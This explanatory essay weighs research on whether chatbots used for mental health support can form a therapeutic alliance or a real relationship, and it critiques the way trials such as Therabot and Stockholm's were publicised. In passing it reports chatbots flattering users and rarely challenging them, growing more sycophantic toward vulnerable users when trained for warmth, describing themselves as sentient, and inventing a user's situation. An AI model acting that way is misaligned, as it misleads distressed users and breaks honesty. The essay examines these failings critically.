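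Comparisons with published norms are also limited because the people being helped differ, as well as the helpers. Clare's users found it through online advertisements, and many said they chose a chatbot to avoid embarrassment or worries about how they looked in face-to-face therapy. People with that motive may rate a chatbot more highly because it isn't a person.

The high early ratings also did not go with lasting use. Of 348 people who actively used Clare, only 53 (15%) met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 (6%) for the eight-week one, though some of the others may have kept using Clare and skipped the questionnaires. Among the 53, alliance rose by 0.20 points (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42), but people who felt no connection had probably left by then. Schäfer and colleagues say they can't attribute any of the changes to Clare.

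### Does the rating predict improvement?

An alliance rating could still be useful if it predicted who gets better, whatever it measures. Shoshani (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, found that distressed university students who perceived a stronger alliance with a chatbot used it more and improved more. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes the link between alliance and symptoms as indirect. The most natural explanation is that students who liked the chatbot used it more and that using it helped, though students who were already improving may instead have found it easier to like and to keep using. The platform also had a human support team on call at all hours, according to a news release on EurekAlert!, so some students may have had people in mind when they rated the alliance.

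The Stockholm trial is more informative because it measured alliance and symptoms repeatedly. Higher alliance ratings preceded slightly milder anxiety. Hlynsson and colleagues averaged the weekly scores into three phases and controlled for earlier anxiety. A person whose alliance rating was one standard deviation higher had anxiety 0.07 standard deviations lower in the next phase, which is less than one point on the 68-point scale. Earlier anxiety did not significantly predict later alliance (coefficient 0.04).

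Hlynsson and colleagues see this as a sign that changes in alliance come before changes in symptoms. The difference between the two directions supports this only weakly, because one small coefficient only just reached significance and the other did not. The researchers also tried to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, but had too little data. They write that the pattern held whoever wrote the feedback, but the model they report pools all four feedback groups, so it can't show that an alliance with AI predicts improvement as well as an alliance with a therapist does.

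They also cite a study of a relaxation app for people with cancer, which had a scripted conversational agent. Users who gave it higher ratings for goals and tasks were less distressed later. This resembles the pattern in the pooled studies of internet treatment.

With language models, researchers could vary the alliance itself, an experiment that Flückiger, Wampold and their colleagues thought nobody could run. They could give half the users a model that negotiates goals and the other half a model that accepts whatever goals the user proposes, while keeping the exercises identical. If the first group felt a stronger alliance and also improved more, that would be much better evidence than any correlation that the alliance helps people improve.

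### Feeling understood

Models do well when people judge their replies without knowing who wrote them. In a blind comparison by Lamm and colleagues, clinicians rated a model's replies to patients with persistent physical symptoms as slightly more empathic than therapists' replies. Brünahl cites a study in which a chatbot's replies got significantly higher empathy ratings than psychotherapists' replies. Hlynsson and colleagues cite one in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers to everyday mental health problems at least as authentic, professional and practical as human answers. They add that clinicians and laypeople often do little better than chance at telling the two apart.

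Most of these raters were reading about somebody else's problem. They were judging the empathy the helper expressed, which is one of Barrett-Lennard's three places to look for empathy, and a patient may or may not feel that they have received it. Evidence from users points the same way but is weaker, because they know they are talking to a machine. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that students in a small pilot felt heard by a CBT chatbot. It also cites a test of a GPT-4 chatbot in which users rated its empathy at about 8.7 out of 10 and none reported feeling misunderstood.

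Judging single replies probably favours models. In the comparison Brünahl cites, the chatbot offered support more often, while the psychotherapists asked more clarifying questions and explored unhelpful patterns. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) describes another comparison with the same result, in which the chatbots reassured too much and gave advice too early, while the therapists kept people talking. A warm paragraph looks more empathic on the page than "What happened just before you pulled over?", even though the therapist needs the answer to that question to understand the situation. In Campellone's trial, one user wrote only that they felt hungover, and the chatbot expressed empathy for a situation it had made up, replying that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

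In an experiment that Hlynsson and colleagues describe, telling readers who had written each reply raised their ratings of the human replies and left their ratings of the AI replies much the same, so the AI replies fell behind. The words had not changed, so readers must have been responding to something else, perhaps that a person had taken the trouble to write. This fits the caution in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* that a response people experience as empathic shouldn't be equated with human empathy or mutual understanding.

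In the Stockholm trial, by contrast, the label made no detectable difference to the alliance. People told that an AI wrote their feedback rated the alliance 0.65 points lower on average, with an interval from 2.86 lower to 1.57 higher. This may be partly because the labels shifted people's beliefs about the author without firmly convincing them. Authorship may also matter less to someone who gets useful comments on their own homework every week than to someone judging a stranger's reply once.

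### When patient and helper fall out

Even a good alliance can have ruptures, in which the patient may reject a goal, stop cooperating with a task, or feel hurt by something the therapist said. The patient may complain openly or withdraw, and withdrawal is easier to miss.

Suppose the therapist suggests that the man drive on the ring road this week, and he says "Fine" in a flat voice. She notices and asks what he thinks of the plan. He admits that he felt pushed and didn't intend to go. She accepts that she moved too fast and explains why she still thinks the ring road matters, and they settle on one junction with little traffic. He now has a task he believes in. He may also have learned that he can object to someone without ending the relationship, which could help him more than the drive if he has spent years avoiding arguments at home.

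Both Brünahl and Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, cite research that links repaired ruptures to better outcomes. Researchers don't randomly assign patients to have disagreements with their therapists, so this evidence has the same weaknesses as other alliance research. Patients who can work through a disagreement might have done well anyway.

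If the man told a compliant chatbot that the ring road exercise was too much, it would probably apologise and offer an easier one. That would end the tension, but he wouldn't hear why the harder task was worth doing, and his avoidance would have worked again. If he typed "Fine", the chatbot might take him at his word. He could also close the app, and unless it sends reminders, no one would check on him. Some people who stopped using Clare may have left after ruptures like these, but we can't tell how many from the usage figures.

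The direct evidence comes mainly from written tests, such as the one by Lee and colleagues. In that test, models labelled ruptures well but started solving the problem too soon to repair them fully. Volpato and colleagues cite research by Anthropic, Claude's developer, which found that Claude rarely challenged people who came to it for emotional support, except for safety reasons such as discouraging self-harm. A helper that seldom disagrees will cause few ruptures and so have few to repair.

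Kabrel leaves open whether AI can support this process at all, and thinks the process matters most for personality disorders and trauma within relationships, where patients may need to experience a conflict that ends well. Brünahl is more certain that current chatbots can't support it, but blames their tendency to flatter and notes that some developers are working on that, so the limit may not be permanent. Brünahl also raises a problem that better training might not fix. Patients tolerate being challenged partly because they already trust the therapist, and a user challenged in the same way by an app may decide that it is malfunctioning and leave.

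### Always available, never shocked

Some writers expect software to strengthen the common factors. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* argues that AI could achieve the strong alliance Bordin wanted because it is immediate and always available. How people used Therabot supports part of this argument. They often started conversations themselves, and used it more when they were likely to feel unwell, such as in the middle of the night, which weekly appointments don't cover. All 24 of Volpato's participants mentioned convenience, and one wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble".

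Freedom from judgement may matter more, because it affects whether people disclose the problem at all. Nicholas Jacobson, Therabot's senior researcher, told Dartmouth he sensed that people felt comfortable with a bot because it wouldn't judge them. Volpato and colleagues cite a study of AI support for social anxiety in which people with more severe problems came to trust the AI because it seemed empathic and non-judgemental, while people with milder symptoms held back because it was inaccurate, forgot things and missed the nuances of their situation. In Wampold's model, the initial bond has to make a person willing to say what is wrong. A chatbot could do that better than a therapist they have just met if their main fear is other people's opinions.

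These advantages also carry risks. Brünahl thinks the risk of dependence is greatest when a system is constantly available and validates everything, because users can mistake a one-sided exchange for a mutual one and come to prefer it to other people. Volpato and colleagues found that the warm, personal and persuasive language that helped build trust also seemed to make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine. A patient who has confided only in a system that never objects has also had no practice at handling disagreement.

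### Is "alliance" the right word?

Supporters of the concept of digital alliance can cite evidence from conversations. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* describes research in which models estimate the strength of an alliance from counselling transcripts, and infers that the observable side of alliance isn't exclusive to two humans. Researchers have also begun to build alliance questionnaires for software. Volpato and colleagues describe one for fully automated apps that covers availability, flexibility and non-judgemental responses. Developers need to know whether users think a program understands their aims and offers them sensible tasks, and a score is useful if it helps predict who will continue.

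Brünahl replies that the word "alliance" gets its authority from hundreds of studies linking alliance to recovery, and almost all the patients in those studies were rating a person. Brünahl proposes "nexus" instead and divides it into three levels. At the informational level, the system gives facts and instructions. At the supportive level, it validates and comforts but avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it knows the person's history, challenges them when that would help and repairs the ruptures that follow. Brünahl places current systems on the first two levels and would reserve alliance questionnaires for the third.

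The warning about borrowed authority is sound, but Brünahl is too strict in holding that agreement on goals can't be genuine without earlier challenge or disagreement. If a man tells his therapist in the first session that he wants to drive again, and she says she wants that too, they have agreed on a goal without any argument. When he rates that agreement, he assumes she would have spoken up if she thought the goal was a bad one. Researchers can test whether a chatbot would object by giving it bad goals. They could also report the three parts of the questionnaire separately, since a high task score may mean much the same for a chatbot as for a therapist, while a high bond score may not.

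## Which benefits depend on a real relationship?

A high bond score shows that a user feels liked, but a real relationship, on which one of Wampold's three pathways rests, requires more. Charles Gelso, the American psychologist most closely associated with the concept, calls its two sides *genuineness* and *realism*. A language model might supply the benefit if a real relationship helps only because of how it feels, but not if it helps because of what the therapist is, however well the model writes.

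### What Gelso's questionnaire measures

The real relationship correlates more strongly with outcome than the alliance does. In a 2019 collection edited by Norcross and Lambert, Gelso and his colleagues pooled 17 studies with 1,502 patients and found a correlation of 0.37, or *d* = 0.80. That correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation in outcome, compared with 8% for the alliance.

The two measures overlap heavily. Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the 24-item and 12-item real relationship inventory-client*, surveyed 700 American adults in therapy and found that ratings of the real relationship and the alliance correlated at 0.68. With all three correlations, we can estimate what each measure predicts when the other is held constant:

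real relationship: (0.37 − 0.28 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.68²) = 0.33

alliance: (0.28 − 0.37 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.68²) = 0.05

Taken literally, this means that a better alliance predicts almost nothing about outcome among patients with equally real relationships. But the three correlations come from different patients, and the one for the real relationship is based on far fewer of them. If the alliance had also correlated with outcome at 0.37 in Gelso's 17 studies, both measures would get 0.22.

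Journals have also retracted part of this literature. They retracted 17 studies from a University of Maryland clinic that Gelso co-directed, according to The Transmitter's *Investigation prompts retraction of 17 studies from now-shuttered clinic*. The university had found that papers included data from people who had not consented. *Retraction of Kivlighan et al. (2016)* (2023) withdrew a study of how the alliance and the real relationship relate to clients' improvement. Missing consent from a few people per study doesn't suggest that the findings were wrong, but the retractions shrink a literature that was already small.

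Only the patient answers the 24 statements on the questionnaire that Stefana's team tested, which include "My therapist liked the real me" and "My therapist's perceptions of me were accurate". A therapist who faked warmth convincingly would score well, so these correlations can't show whether genuineness matters or only the impression of it. *Genuineness* and *realism* scores also correlated at 0.93, which suggests that patients barely distinguish between them. *Discursive angles on the relationship in psychotherapy* adds the objection, which Gelso acknowledges, that it's unclear who gets to decide what is real in a relationship.

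Human therapy doesn't always provide much of a real relationship either. Nearly half of the 700 patients had been in therapy for more than two years, yet the two lowest-scoring statements were that patient and therapist knew each other realistically and that they had expressed deep and genuine caring for one another. Most patients had held their latest session by video or phone, and the questionnaire worked much the same for them as for those seen in person, so a relationship can apparently feel real even when patient and therapist aren't in the same room.

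### Six benefits in one bundle

A relationship with a human helper usually provides several benefits at once, but these have different requirements. Some depend only on what the user experiences. Others require the user to believe something about the helper, so an honest product can offer them only if that belief is true. The rest depend on facts, regardless of what the user feels or believes. The table applies these distinctions to the man who stopped driving after his panic attacks.

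| Benefit | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | The user's experience | He describes an attack, and the reply makes him feel understood |
| Being known over time | A fact: the helper remembers him and has an accurate picture of him | The helper recognises an excuse he also gave in March |
| Being cared about by someone who could have done otherwise | A fact: the helper cares, and was free not to | His therapist wonders how he is on the day of his first drive |
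| Being answerable to someone | A fact: somebody has a stake in what he promised | He has to tell her that he didn't go |
| Practising closeness with a person | A true belief that the helper is a person | He admits he is ashamed, and she doesn't think less of him |
| Belonging | Facts about other people: he has a place among them | His football team asks where he has been |

Some of these lines are debatable. A false belief that somebody cares might comfort a person for years, but the comfort would depend on the mistake. Even *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) calls it unethical for a technology to work only because its users are naive.

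### Feeling heard, and being known

Inzlicht's group makes the best case for counting felt support as a benefit in itself. They ask how a model's words affect the person who receives them, rather than whether the model can be empathic. They argue that human welfare could improve if more people felt understood and cared for. They also point out that people tire of empathizing, avoid doing it with strangers and favour their own group. ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies in their informal trials.

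In a 2018 experiment, everyone confided in a person, but some were told they were talking to a chatbot. The experiment therefore tested the effect of what people believed about their listener, and it found no detectable difference in how they felt afterwards. This supports the view that feeling heard is what helps, at least within one conversation.

A helper needs only the right words to make people feel heard, but what people believe about the helper can weaken the effect. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent studies, confirms that people find text less empathic when they think AI wrote it. Herbener and Damholdt cite research in which people who did not implicitly credit a chatbot with consciousness found its support less helpful. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) also points out that most claims for superior AI empathy rest on replies to short emotional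 passages. A reply that works once may become less effective over many conversations.

Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, accept that chatbots make people feel supported but doubt that the effect is very deep. They call the process structured mirroring. For example, a woman writes that she is overwhelmed by her mother's decline. The chatbot restates this as something heavy and painful, separates her concern for her mother from her fear about what the decline means for herself, and asks which is harder. She feels calmer and her thoughts are better organised, but everything in the exchange came from her. They argue that lasting change usually needs another person, who can see what she can't see in herself.

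This describes many chatbot conversations well, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a model can do. A model's training text contains much that the woman has never considered. The model could point out that she writes about her mother in the past tense, and that observation would come from outside her own thinking whether or not the model counts as a person. The fault Mahat-Shamir's group describes looks more like the excessive agreement covered earlier, which developers can reduce. The group itself says that whether chatbots can bring about lasting change remains an open question.

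Being known over time requires memory and good judgement about a person, and neither obviously requires feelings. Chang and Ruffman name four elements of good therapy: ethical consideration, practical wisdom, empathy and theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else thinks and feels). They conclude that current models fall short of several essential requirements and can't reliably replace professional care. Most of these shortcomings concern what a model can do, so researchers can test for them and better models may overcome them. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) similarly recommends asking which abilities a particular use requires instead of arguing over what "true" empathy is.

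Gelso's *realism* applies to both client and therapist. Over a year, the man also learns what his therapist is like, for example that she is impatient with excuses and hates being late. With a chatbot, this knowledge would remain partly one-sided, because he could learn its habits but a software update might change them overnight.

### Does empathy have to cost something?

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks people value empathy partly as a sign of what to expect in the future. When someone makes an effort to share your distress, you learn that they are close to you and will probably support you next time. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that empathy loses this function when it becomes easy to give, automated or outsourced.

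*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes related experiments in which the preference for humans was strongest when replies expressed shared feeling and care, and weaker when they expressed only understanding. Some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. Participants felt much less positive about a person's reply if they suspected that AI had helped write it.

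A numerical example makes the signalling idea exact. Suppose Ellen fears she is a fraud and thinks there is a 50% chance that people would like her if they knew her. A friend who knows her well is warm to her. This friend is warm to 90% of the people she finds likeable and 30% of the rest, so her warmth is three times as probable if Ellen is likeable, and Ellen should raise her estimate to 75%. A chatbot is warm to 99% of users whatever they are like, so its warmth should leave Ellen's estimate at 50%.

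Herbener and Damholdt reach a similar conclusion through *reflected appraisal*, in which people form a view of themselves from what others seem to think of them. If Ellen knows that no one formed an impression of her, friendly words aren't evidence that she is worth liking. Herbener and Damholdt use the term "genuineness gap" for the mismatch between a machine's friendly behaviour and the user's awareness that it is a machine.

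But the same reasoning creates a problem for therapists. They are trained to be warm and accepting towards nearly everyone, so their warmth is little evidence that they like Ellen in particular. They are also paid for their time, and professional rules stop them becoming her friends. If empathy worked mainly as a signal of liking and future closeness, a therapist's empathy should hardly work at all. Perry's account therefore fits friendship better than therapy. A therapist can still send a signal by doing more than the job demands, for example by remembering which junction frightened a patient most. Inzlicht's group concedes that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them in particular, but considers this an open question.

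The experiments also measure what people value, which isn't the same as what makes them better. Someone might wait a week for a human reply and be just as depressed after receiving it. In the Stockholm trial, telling participants that an AI had written the feedback made no detectable difference to their anxiety, although few fully believed the label.

There is some evidence that the truth matters more in a crisis. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined crisis counselling in which clients suspected that their counsellor was a machine. Counsellors who acknowledged the doubt and reassured the client got markedly better outcomes than those who avoided it. The reassurance may not have caused the difference, because counsellors who handle this doubt well may be more skilled in general. But a language model can't honestly offer the same reassurance, even if it acknowledges the doubt, because the true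 answer confirms what the client feared.

### Learning that people can be trusted

Karen Yirmiya and Peter Fonagy start from a different idea, *epistemic trust*, which is the readiness to learn from someone because they seem authentic and reliable. Fonagy helped develop mentalization theory, in which therapy improves a person's ability to understand behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings. Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, describe the process in steps:

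- The patient feels that the therapist has understood their own story, including the parts they rarely tell.
- They conclude that the therapist is trustworthy and lower their guard.
- They become able to think more flexibly about their own mind and other people's.
- They use this outside therapy, where they learn from other people and revise old expectations about them.

People who grew up with neglect or abuse often have good reasons for mistrust, so they may need the early steps most. Yirmiya and Fonagy argue that a language model can imitate understanding but has no goodwill or moral responsibility for the user to trust. They also argue that the user can't practise working out what the helper thinks of them, because a model has no mind to understand.

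Part of this argument conflicts with evidence that Yirmiya and Fonagy cite. Users often see language models as more intelligent, impartial and truthful than people, and overestimate the models' accuracy. People are evidently willing to learn from a machine, sometimes far too willing, and Yirmiya and Fonagy list this credulity among the dangers. In one study they describe, telling users that an AI had benevolent motives raised their trust in it. The early steps therefore seem to depend on how users perceive the helper. The final step is harder for a model to support, because trust in software may not lead to trust in people.

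Herbener and Damholdt give a clearer reason to expect trouble there. In a *corrective emotional experience*, someone expects a bad reaction from another person and gets a good one. The man who stopped driving might be convinced that anyone who knew how frightened he gets would despise him. If he tells his therapist and she doesn't despise him, he has evidence against that belief. If he tells a chatbot and it responds kindly, his belief survives, because it was about people and he has only learned how a chatbot responds.

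The reasoning is the same as for exposure. A driving simulator could teach him to handle a busy junction and might give him the confidence to try one, but he has to drive on the ring road to find out what happens there. The argument requires only that the helper be one of the people he is afraid of, and that he know it. It doesn't rely on empathy requiring effort or sacrifice, or on any claim about what goes on inside a machine.

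Rehearsing with a language model may still help. Yirmiya and Fonagy allow that imagining a mind behind the replies might exercise a person's "mentalizing muscles", but say no one yet knows whether that is enough for real growth. A man who has described his shame to software may find it easier to describe it to his wife. He still has to discover that people who aren't trained to be kind can be kind too. Human therapy has a milder version of this problem, because a therapist is also an unusually safe person to practise with.

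Not every client needs a real relationship with a therapist. Herbener and Damholdt point out that the relationship may play different roles for different clients, and suggest that artificial agents shouldn't treat those for whom it is likely to be the main cause of improvement. These are most obviously people whose relationships have been chaotic or frightening. Someone with insomnia and a happy marriage might lose very little by seeing an artificial agent instead.

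### Answering to someone, and belonging

Software can supply part of supportive accountability, such as a message on Friday evening asking about the drive. But the therapist set aside an hour for the man and hoped he would make the drive, so if he didn't, he has to face someone he may have let down. Some people find that useful, but others find it so unpleasant that they cancel the appointment. An automated reminder may work better for them.

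The therapist is also answerable to the patient. If her advice harms him, he can confront her or complain to those who license her. Yirmiya and Fonagy argue that the technology can't be held accountable, so human professionals and institutions must be. A company could arrange this by making a named clinician responsible for its users, without changing the model.

Belonging is different because a therapist can't supply much of it either. Therapy may relieve isolation for an hour a week, but it is private and paid for, it usually ends, and the therapist doesn't become part of the client's social life. A therapist can help a client get back to his football team, though, and a language model that taught behavioural activation could encourage the same thing. Yirmiya and Fonagy think AI may be particularly useful in group therapy, where it could assist while the members relate to one another.

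### If a model had experiences of its own

In their framework, Herbener and Damholdt assume that artificial agents have no inner states, and Yirmiya and Fonagy assume much the same. Neither pair tries to prove this. We can use the six benefits to see how much depends on that assumption.

If this is correct, a model could still make people feel heard, have a lot of information about them, and check on their homework. But no one would be there to care about them or to be let down when they skipped an exercise.

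Even if a model did have experiences and cared how the man's drive went, that wouldn't be enough, because the benefit in the table also includes a choice to give him attention. If training had made the model warm towards everyone and it had no way to withdraw, its attention would be less like a friend's and more like that of someone under orders. It would also give up less than a therapist, who can't give the same hour to anybody else, because the same model can hold thousands of conversations at once. It might still care about each person, as a parent of several children does, but the time it spent with him would not be evidence of that.

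He would also have trouble finding out whether the model has feelings. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, and developers train them to sound kind. A model with no feelings could therefore write the same sentences as one that had them. He would need evidence from outside the conversation to have a good reason for his belief, even if it were true.

Even if the model did care about him, he still couldn't use it to practise closeness with a person. It could accept his shame, but it would not be one of the people whose contempt he expects, though he might come to value its opinion for its own sake. His sense of belonging would change only slightly, because he would have gained one companion while his team would still be a player short on Sunday. Whether the model has experiences therefore matters mainly for being cared about and being answerable.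 If it does have them, a lonely user would still face much the same practical problem.

Herbener and Damholdt's argument depends more on what users think machines are than on what machines actually are. The genuineness gap appears when people are aware that nobody is there, and narrows when they come to see the machine as having a mind. Some people do this readily, and the research Herbener and Damholdt cite links this tendency to loneliness and social anxiety, among other things. If their assumption is correct, the relationship pathway would work best for those who misunderstand the helper most, many of whom would have few other relationships to compare it with.

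### Brief relief and lasting connection

Experiments show that a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another study, the companion kept reducing loneliness over the course of a week. Feeling heard was associated with much of the improvement, as defenders of empathic AI would expect.

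These results reflect how lonely people felt soon after the conversation. Loneliness is painful, so relieving it for an evening is worthwhile, but a person could feel less lonely every night for a year without getting to know anyone.

In a four-week trial, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

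Fang's team randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may be linked to loneliness because lonely people talked more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether having one was better or worse than having none. The results do make it less likely that heavy use commonly builds people's confidence and leads them to make friends. If it did, the heaviest users should have been seeing more of other people, unless they had started out far more isolated than the other participants.

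Evidence about who is drawn to these systems is mixed. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite research in which lonelier people were less inclined to trust AI. But loneliness also seems to make people more likely to see a mind in it. Among regular users of Replika, a companion chatbot, those who saw a mind in it tended to be more attached to it and more psychologically dependent on it. Perhaps many lonely people never start using these systems, while some of those who do become very involved. An average across all users would not show either pattern.

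Heavy use could damage relationships long before the damage shows up in loneliness scores. Inzlicht's group worries that people who get used to AI's tireless sympathy will be disappointed by their friends' more limited sympathy, which would worsen the isolation that empathic AI might otherwise relieve. APS's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports that researchers have a similar concern about support that never involves friction. Friends are less pleasant to talk to when they are tired or think you behaved badly. These predictions are reasonable, but four weeks is too short to test them. Meanwhile, Mahat-Shamir and colleagues suggest that clinicians treat it as a warning sign when someone relies on the chatbot more and more but their daily life doesn't improve.

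A better study would randomly assign lonely people to a companion chatbot, regular conversations with a volunteer, or neither, and follow them for a year. Another group could get a chatbot designed to help them contact people they already know. Researchers would need to ask everyone how lonely they felt, how many people they had seen that week, and whether there was anyone they could call at night. They could then withdraw the chatbots and volunteers and ask again three months later. People would still have somebody to talk to if their chatbot had helped them connect with others, but would be about where they started if it had only relieved their loneliness.

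## What can honestly be claimed for AI support?

Companies and universities will make claims about what AI support does without waiting for a year-long trial. Some of these claims are modest and others very ambitious, and a common mistake is to back an ambitious claim with evidence that supports only a modest one.

### Five claims and the evidence each needs

| Claim | What would establish it | Where the evidence stands |
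|---|---|---|
| Users feel better afterwards | Symptom scores before and after, including scores from people who quit | Good for several products |
| Users do better than with no help | A randomised comparison with people who wait or get nothing | Probably true for depression, with a small average benefit; weaker for anxiety |
| The conversation adds to the written material | A randomised comparison with the same lessons and exercises and no conversation | No good evidence of a benefit for symptoms |
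| It matches a therapist | A non-inferiority trial against therapists whose help is known to work, with the margin fixed beforehand | No trial has shown this |
| It understands or cares about the user | For understanding, tests of what it gets right about a person. For caring, evidence about the model itself | Understanding varies by task; caring is unknown |

The evidence for the second claim is growing. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a March 2026 meta-analysis of 39 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced depression (effect size 0.31) and anxiety (0.28). Thirty-five of those trials had a high risk of bias, and the depression results suggested that some disappointing trials had not been published.

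The order of the claims is only approximate. A model could match a therapist without its conversation adding anything, if the therapist's part in that programme added nothing either. Caring is separate from effectiveness, since a model might beat every therapist on symptom scores without feeling anything, or give bad advice despite caring deeply.

Which claim matters depends on what a person would otherwise do. One of the 18 Americans interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. For that person, it is useful to know that a chatbot does better than nothing. Someone thinking of leaving their therapist for a chatbot needs evidence for the fourth claim.

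A trial's results also apply only to the product and conditions tested. In the Therabot trial, a research team read users' conversations and stepped in when something went wrong. Another company can't claim Therabot's results for its own chatbot, and Dartmouth couldn't claim them for an unmonitored version of Therabot.

### Dartmouth's 51%

Therabot became famous for a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, but that figure is evidence for the first claim only. Dartmouth's announcement mentioned the 104-person control group but not how much their depression improved, so readers couldn't tell how much of the 51% would have happened anyway.

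The announcement also reported that people could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree "comparable to working with a mental health professional", based on ratings that patients in other research had given their therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, went further and suggested that Therabot might match "the best treatment you can get in the care system", which is the fourth claim, although his evidence was for the second.

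Some smaller errors also overstate the benefit. According to the announcement, all Therabot users had a marked reduction in symptoms, but an average can't show that everyone improved. It also describes the reductions as exceeding what clinicians consider statistically significant, but statistical significance concerns whether chance could explain a result, while clinicians judge whether an improvement is big enough to matter. Six hours of use is equivalent to about eight therapy sessions only in length.

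The announcement did include serious cautions. Michael Heinz, the first author, warned that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. But readers who remember one thing will remember the 51%. The data would support this version:

In one trial, people with depression improved more over eight weeks with Therabot than people on a waiting list did. Therabot users' symptom scores fell by 51%, but scores on the waiting list also fell, and the difference between the groups was about 24% of the starting score. Researchers monitored the conversations. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, though users rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients in other studies have rated theirs with therapists.

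### "Almost equally" in Stockholm

The headline on Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) was that social anxiety had improved "almost equally regardless of who provided the support". The university reported that average scores fell from about 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and 26 with a therapist's, so "almost equally" is a fair description of the scores. The trial did not establish that the two kinds of feedback are about equally good, because it couldn't rule out that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin the researchers had set, but most readers will take the headline to mean that they are.

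More importantly, the announcement mentions a group that did the programme without any feedback but omits that this group improved about as much as the others. This omission makes the headline suggest that AI can do the therapist's job, when the trial gives no sign that anyone's feedback made a difference.

Per Carlbring, who led the study, was careful in his own comments. He told the university that the team had not shown that AI could replace psychologists, and that a larger study would test whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent. A headline writer could have kept to the same standard:

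Adults with social anxiety improved during an online CBT programme whether an AI or a therapist commented on their homework, and those who received no comments improved about as much. The trial was too small to show that the AI's comments were as good as the therapists'.

### Four words that promise too much

"Therapist" describes a person's training, licence and duties, so a chatbot isn't a therapist however well it performs, just as tax software isn't an accountant even if it makes no mistakes. The word also leads people to expect protections they may not have. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Diel, Torous and colleagues point out that US medical privacy rules don't automatically cover chatbots, even those sold for health support. They suggest that labels such as "therapy bot" may lead people to reveal medical details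 they would otherwise withhold.

The word "therapy" is harder to use accurately, because it can mean a set of exercises or the whole service a professional provides. A company can truthfully write that its app teaches exercises from CBT. If it writes that the app provides CBT, readers may assume that the app will assess their problem, choose a suitable treatment and detect if they get worse. The term "CBT-based" describes where the exercises came from, but not whether they work in the app.

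Researchers use "alliance" to name a questionnaire score, but an advertisement that promises a therapeutic alliance suggests a commitment on both sides. An honest advertisement would give the score and quote one of the statements people rated. *Engagement-Optimized Care* similarly distinguishes rapport from a therapist's obligations, which include using clinical judgement, answering to institutions and challenging habits that keep a person distressed. A user can feel strong rapport with a product even if its maker has accepted none of these obligations.

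A company can report that clinicians rated its chatbot's replies as empathic, if they did, but that finding is about the text and doesn't justify calling the chatbot "an empathic companion". Diel and colleagues describe a *therapeutic misconception*, in which users overestimate the help a chatbot can give because it seems to care. Describing the chatbot with words such as "compassionate" may encourage this misconception. The idea is plausible, but only two of the conceptual articles they reviewed raise it, and nobody knows how often it happens.

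### When a model writes "I care about you"

A model also makes claims during conversations, and a marketing department can't check each one. A distressed user could take "I care about you" as a polite formula, like "Dear" at the top of a letter, as a report of a feeling, or as a promise to be there later.

There is a good case for warm language. Some of the Stockholm participants who received AI feedback wrote that no one had ever understood them so well. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, people said they got help putting their feelings into words, and one person who always felt judged by people felt no shame with a chatbot. Human therapists also use conventional warmth, and people don't consider it lying when a therapist having a bad day says they are glad to see a patient. A warm sentence may comfort a user who knows that software wrote it, much as a novel comforts a reader.

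But the Stockholm replies also show what can go wrong. Some participants were grateful to a therapist who didn't exist, and who they said had truly chosen the right profession. The researchers had ethical approval to mislead people and offered to tell them the truth afterwards, though only about one in five wanted to know. A company that misled its users in this way would not have that justification.

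Telling users they are talking to an AI doesn't solve the problem, because they may still believe the AI cares. *Engagement-Optimized Care* cites case-based research on prolonged conversations, some involving delusions or emotional dependency, in which chatbots described themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages. It also cites a finding that training a model to be warm makes it substantially more likely to tell users what they want to hear, especially when they disclose that they are vulnerable. Warmth may therefore also make a model's answers less accurate for some users.

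A model can be warm toward the user without making claims about its own feelings. "That sounds exhausting, and you've been handling it alone" is kind, and the user can check it against what they wrote. Nobody yet knows whether such statements help as much as "I care about you". Researchers could find out by giving two groups the same model and, for one group, instructing it to leave out statements about its own feelings.

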